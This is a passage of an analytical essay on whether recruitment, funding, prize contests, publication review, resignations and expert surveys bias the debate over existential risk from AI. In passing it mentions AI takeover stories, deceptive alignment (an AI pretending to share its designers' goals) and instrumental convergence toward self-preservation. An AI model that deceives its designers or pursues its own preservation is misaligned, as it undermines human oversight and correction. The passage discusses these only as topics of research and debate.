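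Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. However, they worked from the models' summaries rather than the interviews, so they couldn't have noticed any bias the models introduced in writing them. An earlier version of the system had extracted 109 arguments from the same 30 summaries. The number nearly doubled without any change in what the guests had said, which is a good reason not to rely on raw counts.

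Sorting arguments by side was difficult as well. The optimistic catalogue included four speakers' complaint that fear of doom distracts people from more concrete harms, while the pessimistic one included another speaker's similar complaint that talk of an AI uprising hides present dangers. The models in the three-part system often agreed, but models trained on similar text can share a bias. A better check would be to give them matched summaries with the conclusions reversed and see whether they still extract more premises from the pessimistic version.

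### Estimating how many arguments are missing

Bensinger thought that both sides had already searched long enough for a difference in effort to matter much less. Part of that claim is about numbers, and biologists have a method for estimating how many items two searches have both missed. To count fish, they catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates how much of the population was in the first.

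For two lists of arguments, the formula is:

estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both

Suppose one list has 40 arguments and a second has 30, including 24 of the first list's 40. The second list's compiler then seems to have found 60% of the arguments that exist. If 30 arguments are 60% of the total, the total is 50. The two lists together contain 46 different arguments, which leaves 4 on neither.

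Medical researchers have used this method to check their literature searches. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* compared a database search of one diabetes journal with a hand search of the same journal. In *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles*, researchers who had found 40 articles about the quality of trauma care estimated that they had missed 3, with a margin of error from 0 to 6.

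The method assumes that the two searches were independent and that every item was equally easy to find. If either assumption fails, the estimate can be far too low. Each row below has the same two lists, so the estimate is always 50.

| How the compilers made the lists | True total | First list | Second list | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent searches, all arguments equally easy to find | 50 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 4 |
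| The second compiler found 10 arguments, 4 of them on the first list, and copied 20 more from it | 100 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| There are 30 obvious arguments and 120 obscure ones; the first compiler found 30 and 10, the second 24 and a different 6 | 150 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 104 |

In the second row, copying makes the overlap large, so the second search looks much more thorough than it was. In the third row, neither compiler copied, but both found the obvious arguments and few others.

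The method also can't detect arguments that neither search could have found, such as those nobody has written down. Bennett, Latham and colleagues reviewed trials of strength training for older people and used the overlap between their searches to estimate that they had missed 3 studies. Trim and fill, which estimates how many more studies would make a lopsided funnel plot symmetrical, gave a figure of 16. Unpublished studies, which the searches couldn't have found, could account for the difference, though a funnel plot can be lopsided for other reasons.

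### Catalogues of sceptical arguments

Published catalogues of sceptical arguments are poorly suited to a two-list estimate because they aren't independent. Yampolskiy listed 35 objections in six categories and said his catalogue built on earlier lists, including one by Alan Turing. The 2023 catalogue shares an author with Yampolskiy's and repeats some of its text almost word for word, so a large overlap between the two would be evidence of copying rather than completeness.

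Both catalogues were also made by people who wanted to refute what they listed. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sorted objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". One objection they list is that a catastrophe requires many steps, any of which might fail. They replied that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated, which doesn't address the probability that every step happens. A catalogue like this can show that an objection exists, but readers should look elsewhere for its strongest version.

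Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, were more careful. They set out premises and conclusions for the three objections that they considered most popular:

- The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is causing now. They found little evidence for this, since attention to present harms had held steady or grown.
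- The argument from human frailty is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human recklessness, malice or error, so people should work on those instead. They replied that this work might itself require studying how AI could take over.
- The checkpoints argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, for instance by not building it, keeping it away from weapons or switching it off. They agreed that choices made beforehand matter, but thought the later checkpoints underestimated what a superintelligent system could do.

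Only the checkpoints argument directly supports the view that the danger is small. The first two are mainly about what people should work on, and someone could accept both and still think extinction likely. An outsider who counts arguments "against AI risk" should therefore separate those about the size of the risk from those about priorities. Swoboda and colleagues observed that hardly any academic work develops the sceptical position systematically. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development, but the observation is against the interest of those who want a pause, because it suggests the strongest sceptical case may still be unwritten.

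A two-list estimate from these sources would be almost meaningless. If all three popular objections match items among Yampolskiy's 35, the estimated total is 35 × 3 ÷ 3 = 35, which implies that his list is complete. If a stricter judge decides that only two match, the estimate rises to 35 × 3 ÷ 2 = 52.5. Popular objections are also the most likely to appear on any list, so even a perfect match would not show how many obscure ones are missing.

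The podcast study provides a more independent list. The models grouped the arguments about existential risk by the causal story they relied on, which produced 38 optimistic stories and 32 pessimistic ones. Several of the optimistic stories have no obvious match among Yampolskiy's 35 headings. One is that rival AIs would keep each other in check. Another is that if civilisation collapsed, an AI that depends on human infrastructure would stop working, while some humans would survive. His 2021 list therefore seems to have had gaps, although some of these stories may be newer than the list.

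The podcast catalogue also allows a rough estimate that Koçak and colleagues did not make. If many stories come from only one speaker, more interviews would probably turn up new ones. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which ecologists use to estimate unseen species, puts the minimum number missing at:

(number seen once)² ÷ (2 × number seen twice)

On the optimistic side, 16 stories each came from only one speaker and 9 from two, so at least 16² ÷ (2 × 9), or about 14, are missing. On the pessimistic side, 14 came from only one speaker and 5 from two, so the same formula gives about 20 missing stories. Adding the missing stories to the observed ones gives a total of about 52 for each side.

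These figures depend on how finely the models divided the stories. Two of the optimistic stories are about using AI to spread life beyond Earth, and merging such near-duplicates would lower the estimate. The figures also cover only what guests like Fridman's would say in conversation, which leaves out arguments that take years to develop. Still, they don't support the idea that few arguments remain to be found on either side. They can't show whether the missing arguments are any good. Some of the stories that only one guest told are weak, such as the claim that AI sex devices will replace men as a step towards replacing humanity, and the missing ones may be no better.

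## Who enters, what is rewarded and who leaves

Until somebody runs tests like these, outsiders have to rely on observations of how AI safety organisations and AI companies recruit, reward, publish and lose people. Much of this evidence shows only that an institution could select for one side's arguments, and nobody has checked whether it does. Stronger evidence would be a rule that shuts one side out, or a comparison of how people or arguments of equal merit from the two sides fared.

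### Training and hiring

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, has described with colleagues how it grows. UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a talk in which Ahmed named four places where this growth happens: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In Ahmed's account, the community uses these both to attract members and to produce knowledge, and each reinforces the other.

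The same overlapping groups may therefore filter one person's work several times. Four filters with an R of 1.3 each multiply to a combined R of about 2.9, whereas four fair filters leave it at 1. Ahmed's description shows where selection could build up, but it doesn't include a measurement of R at any of the four filters.

Critics' publications can select for one view too. Ahmed also contributed to a journal's special issue that, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, portrays computer science publishing as constrained by the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists. Other papers in the issue discussed how to debunk robot rights and the promise of utopia through advanced AI. Someone who thought the AI safety community reasoned well would have had little reason to submit a paper.

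In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer by early December 2025, the journalist Celia Ford reported that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI". She wrote that a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism also funded much of the training for new researchers. One training programme, MATS, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, and its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's.

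The article disclosed that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. This funding evidently didn't stop the publication from criticising the field. But the article criticised the field's insularity and never argued that the danger from AI is small, so it can't show how the funder would respond to that conclusion.

Familiarity also helps people get in. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet". The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, even if they work on alignment professionally.

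An organisation that prefers to recruit people it knows can favour one side of the AI risk debate even if it ignores applicants' views. Suppose 100 equally able people apply. The organisation already knows 40 of them, and 36 of those are worried about AI. Of the 60 strangers, 30 are worried. It accepts half of the people it knows and a tenth of the strangers, whatever their views. It therefore recruits 20 acquaintances, 18 of them worried, and 6 strangers, 3 of them worried. Worried people make up 66% of the applicants but 81% of the recruits, and a worried applicant is about 2.2 times as likely to get in as one who isn't worried.

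Nobody has published the figures that would show whether this happens. One commenter on the Transformer article thought most of its criticism was a few years out of date. The commenter wrote that programmes had concentrated on effective altruists and LessWrong users before ChatGPT, because most interested people belonged to those groups, but now try to recruit outsiders. BlueDot Impact, for example, buys advertisements on LinkedIn. Another commenter pointed out that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made a large effort to involve traditional academics.

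Universities filtered people in the opposite direction. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who researches how AI models work internally, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A doctoral student who found the arguments for danger convincing would have had a good reason to keep quiet or go elsewhere. This filter may partly explain both the worried community's one-sidedness and academics' lack of worry. It has probably weakened, since Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students.

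### What recruiters gain

People who bring others into the field have an incentive that researchers lack. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, describes a newcomer who thinks they could double their impact by recruiting two similar people. The post calls this a pyramid scheme argument and notes that if everyone followed it, nobody would do the research.

How recruiters are measured also affects which arguments newcomers hear. A recruiter who counts people entering the field gains nothing from a participant who studies the arguments carefully and reasonably decides that the risk is small, so the recruiter does better by presenting the most persuasive arguments, which may not be the soundest. A Transformer reader gave the example of a funder that wants a certain number of people to move into full-time AI safety work. If the funder also counted people who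 could explain the best objections, recruiters would have a reason to teach them.

The most serious accusation about recruitment concerns workshops on reasoning run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Sempere's 2023 essay quoted a departed CFAR cofounder, who wrote that the organisation's real drive had been to keep holding workshops that wowed people, with a usually hidden aim of luring them into fear of AI and possibly recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. Sempere had been involved in a summer camp that CFAR organised until 2019, and thought that isolating people from their normal lives made them receptive to strange ideas, whether right or wrong, but called this a personal impression that might not generalise. One of the camp's instructors said the camp had since separated from CFAR and tried to fix these problems.

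Bensinger replied that he had heard conflicting stories about CFAR and didn't trust the reports of some former staff. He thought such an organisation could realistically go wrong in the way the cofounder described, and he wanted to hear from other early staff. Neither of the two workshops he had attended, in 2013 and 2018, had seemed dishonest to him. He also thought the cofounder had stretched the meaning of one CFAR slogan, which made him doubt the cofounder's other claims more.

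Neither witness is neutral. The cofounder had left and regretted much of what happened, while Bensinger worked for MIRI, which supposedly gained from the recruiting. A participant would also be unlikely to notice a hidden aim, so Bensinger's good experience is only weak evidence against one. If the cofounder is right, the workshops were a form of selection, because they pushed people towards worry however good the arguments were. Surveys of participants before and after the workshops, along with surveys of applicants who didn't get a place, would be better evidence than either account.

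Sempere also observed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and suspected social pressure. The observation alone doesn't show that social pressure is the cause. These people may instead have met better arguments there, or moved because they were already becoming worried.

### A contest for one conclusion

Prize competitions publish their rules, so outsiders can see what they reward. The 2022 *AI Safety Arguments Competition* offered $20,000 for short arguments that AI risk is real and important. Entrants could submit paragraphs or one-liners of up to 25 words, written for policymakers, technology executives or machine learning researchers. The organisers promised to judge entries on how effective and sound they were, and banned misleading ones.

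A commenter complained that the contest paid for arguments designed to convince, and only for arguments on one side. The second complaint is correct. The rules selected arguments by side, since even an excellent argument that the risk is small could not have won. The ban on misleading entries does not change that, because a one-sided selection can consist entirely of true statements.

The Center for AI Safety, which announced the contest's results, received more than 800 entries. Its staff and 29 volunteers picked about the best tenth, which the center released in *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*. It then offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 for explanations of AI safety that the public could understand.

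An outsider who reads that collection knows how its authors selected it and can treat it like a report of coin flips that lists only the heads. Later readers may not see the label, because the organisers planned to use winning entries in executive summaries and outreach, and winners had to place their text in the public domain. A policymaker might then read a sentence from the collection in a briefing and take it for the briefing writer's own conclusion.

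The contest probably had little effect on how many arguments for danger exist, because its prize fund was small and many entries came from existing work. It mainly affected which arguments got passed on.

### Contests to change a funder's mind

Other contests paid for arguments in either direction. The Future Fund, a charitable fund that relied on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probabilities and offered large prizes to anyone who could change them. The fund said it was really possible that its work on AI was "a misguided sideshow", or that it should focus even more on AI (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*).

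The table gives the fund's main thresholds. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means roughly AI that can cheaply replace human workers in any job. The figures in brackets, which the fund did not calculate, are the likelihood ratios an argument would need to move the fund from its starting estimate to each threshold.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | Prize | Threshold for lowering it | Threshold for raising it |
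|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI causes an existential catastrophe, if it arrives by 2070 | 15% | $500,000 | 7% (2.3) | 35% (3.1) |
| Same claim | 15% | $1.5 million | 3% (5.7) | 75% (17) |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | $500,000 | 10% (2.3) | 45% (3.3) |
| Same claim | 20% | $1.5 million | 3% (8.1) | 75% (12) |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | $500,000 | 30% (3.5) | None |

By this measure, the rules slightly favoured reassuring arguments. An argument that led the fund to halve its odds of catastrophe would have come close to winning $500,000, while one that led it to double them would have fallen well short. The fund also offered $200,000 for an outstanding critique of its position, even one that didn't change its estimates.

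Judges can be biased even when the thresholds are fair. The fund admitted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would acknowledge a mistake. It therefore arranged for an independent panel of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, to review some entries and award any prizes the fund had wrongly withheld.

Beckstead and colleagues did not plan to read every entry. They expected a winning argument to attract praise or a recommendation from people they trusted. The superforecasters would see only highly upvoted or nominated entries. If forum users had undervalued reassuring arguments, neither panel of judges would have seen the ones those users overlooked.

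FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The contest would have tested a common belief among sceptics that experts could easily explain what is wrong with the case that AI is dangerous but can't be bothered.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor contest with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Entrants wrote about the probability of AGI by 2043, or the probability that it would cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. Judges based two-thirds of an essay's score on how far it changed their beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the ideas involved. The judges were its employees, and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

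*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists the winners, chosen from 135 entries. One first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to an essay that rejected human evolution as evidence for a sudden, dangerous change in AI's behaviour. Another winning essay put the chance of deceptive alignment by default at under 1%. In deceptive alignment, an AI only pretends to share its designers' goals. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to a forecasting tournament that it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

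Some readers were alarmed that a major funder seemed to be losing interest in AI risk. In the comments under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft explained that the judges had looked for the best challenges to their own views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. He added that the essays had not changed the judges' views very much.

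That reply doesn't settle whether the sceptical essays were the best available but still not very strong, or the judges were slow to change their minds. The number of sceptical winners is also hard to interpret, because nobody published how many of the 135 entries were sceptical. Six winners drawn at random would all be sceptical 1.6% of the time if half the entries were, and 26% of the time if 80% were. The contest does show that a leading funder of AI safety was willing to pay for and publicise criticism of its own views.

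Forum votes are another kind of reward, but there is very little data available on how critical posts score. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists three posts that competed for the fund's prize. Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk scored 91, and a sceptical post by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman scored 56. A post by Steven Byrnes about defending the world against out-of-control AI scored 75. Critical posts therefore don't always score badly on the forum, but we can't detect a moderate bias in either direction from three posts whose relative quality is unknown.

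### Prizes compared with salaries

Prizes reward finished work, whereas salaries pay people to keep searching for years. The two payments for challenges to Open Philanthropy's views totalled $300,000, about 0.15% of the $205 million that the organisation, under its new name, later gave to groups working on transformative AI. Much of that $205 million went to practical work such as making models safer, and most of it did not pay for arguments that AI is dangerous. But people who do that practical work spend their days thinking about how AI could go wrong, and no comparable group is paid to look for reasons it might not.

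Funders can also influence which methods people use. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how AI models function internally, "misguided". Transformer reported that he attributed the surge to the leaders of Anthropic, an AI company, and to associated grant-makers. Saphra and a coauthor joked that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "there is free pizza". Holman and Bruner described a similar kind of selection, in which money changes a field by helping some methods grow. Interpretability research could find either hidden dangers or grounds for reassurance, so the surge is not evidence of selection for one side of the AI risk debate.

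Money for other views of AI doesn't necessarily fill the gap. *Closing the Gap*, a personal newsletter by bradleclerc, reported that ten foundations had announced $500 million over five years for work on AI in areas such as democracy, education and labour. It called this about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety, but the foundations' total comes to $100 million a year, or about 0.8 times that spending. The money may produce many criticisms of the worried community's priorities, but it gives nobody a particular reason to work out whether an AI catastrophe is improbable.

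### What gets published and checked

Outsiders see little of the field's work before it spreads, partly because conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which feels like three years at the frontier of AI. Many researchers therefore post their work online first. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in conventional venues, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. However, a Transformer commenter said most MATS scholars do publish at a main conference.

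Skipping outside review makes mistakes more likely to survive in both alarming and reassuring work. It would favor alarming work only if reviewers inside the community were harder on reassuring results. Urgency may even keep some of the most alarming views from being published. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, suggested that someone who expects AGI within two years might see writing papers as standing around when they should be acting.

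*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of how often alignment papers follow good practice. Of the ten papers examined, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. Nine substantively discussed their limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and one met the standard for openness about methods and data.

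Ten papers can't establish much about a field. The 95% confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%. If a fifth of all alignment papers had such verification, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 11% of the time. Navaie alone coded the papers, so nobody knows whether another reader would have agreed. Navaie was also proposing rules to fix the problems the pilot found. A larger study with two coders is under way.

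The measure is also strict, because other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, so a paper presenting a new result can rarely cite a replication. The pilot included no ordinary machine learning papers for comparison. It therefore gives a reason to worry about errors in alignment research, but no evidence that those errors lean towards finding danger. The nine discussions of limitations count mildly in the field's favour, although Navaie called this a deliberately low bar.

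Some views never reach a paper or a forum. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer found that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. The interviewer also encountered more opposition to the standard views than expected, and probably more than an outsider would infer.

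Seven interviewees accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about misuse, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. The remaining interviewees did not necessarily disagree with the takeover story, because the interviews did not cover every topic with everyone. When asked about the field's mistakes, people said it relied too much on theoretical argument, had too little independent thought and was too insular.

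The published record may therefore make the community look more uniform than it is, as in Davis's town, where residents limit what they say. But the interviews are weak evidence about whether people hold back reassuring views more than alarming ones. Everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample probably missed both the least and the most worried people.

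### Review inside AI companies

Former OpenAI staff have said that the company's review of publications favours good news about AI. One told the publication Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. A former researcher said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of its downsides.

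This is the most direct testimony about selection by side in any of these institutions, and it implies that R is below 1. But it is only testimony, from an employee who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, and outsiders cannot see the rejected drafts. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being fairly well protected from commercial pressure but expected that such protection would be harder now.

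The review also affects what people choose to study. The former employee said that researchers who expect a paper to be blocked ask themselves why they should spend time on it. Suppose a company's researchers could carry out 100 unflattering projects and 100 flattering ones of equal quality. They start 40 of the unflattering projects, and reviewers approve 50% of the resulting papers. They start 80 of the flattering ones, and reviewers approve 90%. Readers then see 20 unflattering papers and 72 flattering ones. The flattering projects were 3.6 times as likely to be published, but someone who examined only the reviewers' decisions would find that flattering papers were 1.8 times as likely to pass.

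Transformer pointed out that AI company leaders often warn of catastrophe and then present their own company as the one that will build AI safely. A company can profit from a warning about AI in general while suppressing evidence of a fault in its own product. Outsiders should therefore discount a company's alarming statements about future AI as well as its reassuring statements about its current models. An unflattering result that a company publishes about its own model deserves more weight, because the company had a reason to suppress it.

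### Resignations and quiet departures

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged people who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies.

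Giving up a job is good evidence that someone's concern is sincere. It is weaker evidence that they are right, since many colleagues with access to similar information stayed. Two resignations also can't show that worried staff leave more often than others. That would require knowing how many people of each view work at a company and how many of each leave.

If worried people leave more often, this can make opinion more uniform both at the companies and among their critics. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 300 of them worried, and 200 outside critics, 160 of them worried. If 100 worried employees leave and join the critics, the worried share falls from 30% to 22% at the company and rises from 80% to 87% among the critics. If 20 of the critics who aren't worried then take jobs at the company, the critics' share rises to 93%. Nobody has changed their mind, and the total across both groups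 is still 460 worried people out of 1,200.

Each group then loses the people most likely to challenge it. The company would have fewer researchers who want to run unflattering tests, so its publications could become more reassuring even if its reviewers changed nothing. The critics would gain members who know how the company works but can no longer test its unreleased models. Following Bengio's advice might still be right, for instance if staying would help a company do something reckless. But if many people follow it, the public evidence would probably become more polarised.

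People who leave because the danger seems exaggerated attract less attention. They can take another job without explaining why, whereas someone who leaves because they think humanity is in danger has an urgent reason to say so in public. An anonymous commenter on Transformer claimed that people who join AI safety organisations without accepting "the doom thinking" are made to feel crazy or ostracised. If true, this would push people out according to their views, but one unsigned comment is very weak evidence that it is common.

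## What surveys beyond the community show

Most AI researchers did not have to accept an argument about extinction to enter their field, so they were selected differently from the people who write about AI risk. If they reach similar conclusions, selection into the worried community can't fully explain those conclusions.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a median answer of 5% from the 1,321 participants asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was higher, at 16.2% according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026),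 because a minority gave very large figures.

These researchers were far less worried than the people Sempere was addressing, who put the risk at 70% or 80%, but few treated the danger as negligible. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

The numbers are rough. When Grace and colleagues asked a random group of respondents only about humans losing control of AI, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. Of those asked about AI in general, 47% did. The general question includes loss of control, so consistent answers would have made the second figure at least as high as the first, though chance could explain a gap this small.

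The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, despite rapid progress in AI between the surveys. Researchers may have held a stable view, or 5% may be what people write when they mean "unlikely but possible". Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of AI risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question gave examples of very improbable events. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would naturally enter 0% or 1%. Her reply reasonably supports reading the median as a sign of real concern, but it doesn't show that 5% is a careful estimate.

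### The people who did not answer

About 14% of the people invited completed the survey. If half of them gave a probability of 5% or more, they make up 7% of everyone invited. The other 86% might all have given less than 5%, or all 5% or more, so without further assumptions, the share of all invited researchers who would give at least 5% could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The median for everyone invited could be any probability, because fewer than half of them answered.

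Narrowing the range requires some idea of why people declined, and two prominent researchers gave their reasons in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and decided not to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work.

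Dietterich's reason would bias the results towards worry if many sceptics shared it, but Mitchell's would not necessarily bias them. She suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also complained that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics, which a higher response rate would not fix.

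Some critics did answer the survey, including Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam. He later regretted taking part because he thought the questions encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

AI Impacts has published several checks for bias in its survey. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have reduced the overall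 estimate.

The most useful check was the median answer among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. It was also 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the headline result. But excluding enthusiasts does not correct for the absence of people like Dietterich, who had thought about the subject and disliked the survey.

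AI Impacts has collected a little evidence about how common such people are. In 2024 it offered people who declined its survey a quick way to explain why. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did, and two of them mentioned consequences they feared from this kind of research. Suppose a sixth of all non-respondents refused for such reasons and would have given less than 5%, while the rest resembled the respondents. The share giving 5% or more would then fall from 50% to 43%. With a sample of only twelve, the true fraction of non-respondents who refused for such reasons could be nearly half, which would lower the share to about 29%.

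AI Impacts has suggested a better test, which is to pay some randomly chosen researchers much more than the usual $50. If the additional people this brought in were less worried, the original sample was probably biased towards worry.

### Newer surveys and other samples

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but was slow to publish the results. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace answered that they "should be out soon". Three months later, AI Impacts still described them as coming soon. The delay is weak evidence of selection because slow publication is common in research, but outsiders should want to see the results whichever way they came out.

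In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey for its comparison with human experts. It put the survey's question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, including writing about AI risk, so their answers are not an independent check on that writing.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In a 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may have become more worried, but the two questions differ, and people can want a slowdown because of jobs or misuse without expecting extinction.

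Dietterich also complained that respondents did not have to back up their predictions. A panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) comes closer to what he wanted. It began in June 2025, and in its first three rounds experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. Those rounds covered AI progress, scientific discovery, and AI's adoption and social effects. If later rounds ask the same people about catastrophe, researchers will be able to see which of them changed their minds and which stopped answering.

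Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on how the questions are worded. The table compares several groups, including three from earlier surveys that Grace and colleagues summarised.

| Who answered | Result |
|---|---|
| 524 authors from two leading AI conferences, 2019 | Median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome |
| 327 computational linguistics researchers, 2022 | 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century |
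| 216 computer science professors, 2023 | 17% were pessimistic about where AI will end up |
| 2,778 authors from six AI venues, 2023 | Median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
| People who forecast AI progress in 2025 | Three-quarters gave over 10% for an extremely bad outcome |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk | Mean of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment |

The forecasters in the fifth row come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which likened them to junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and its mean was about three times the AI researchers' mean. People interested in the subject clearly tend to be more worried, but the less self-selected groups in the upper rows also included many people who took the possibility of a catastrophe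 seriously.

Some people outside computer science also worry about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that a sizable minority of respondents feared humans would lose control of AI. Their careers didn't depend on the AI safety community, although people willing to complete a survey about AI may already have been unusually interested in the subject.

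### Main worries and probabilities

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024, the University College London team asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the full list. Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Alignment and control had 4.0%, and existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%. Some answers fell under more than one heading, so the percentages can't be added together.

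O'Donovan and colleagues described the figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative long-term dangers. The figure shows that most researchers don't think of extinction first when nobody suggests it, but it doesn't measure how probable they think extinction is. If every researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance that AI will spread harmful misinformation, they might all name misinformation as their main worry, because it is nearly certain and has already begun. Existential risk would then score 0% in the UCL survey and 5% in the AI Impacts survey, even if the same people answered both honestly.

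The 2023 results fit this pattern. In that survey, 86% of respondents thought AI-driven misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. More than half also thought that AI systems doing exactly what people ask for, instead of what they want, was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

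Low response is an even bigger problem for the UCL survey. The team invited 99,516 authors and reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Only 4.3% of those invited were in the final dataset, and 3.7% gave an answer the team could classify. Without assumptions about the others, the share of all invited authors who would name existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. A sceptic who dismisses the AI Impacts survey because 86% of people didn't finish it should be at least as cautious about this one.

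### Why familiarity and worry go together

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, a research fellow at a Cambridge AI safety programme, surveyed 111 experts, about 10% of those he emailed. Most were academics, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation.

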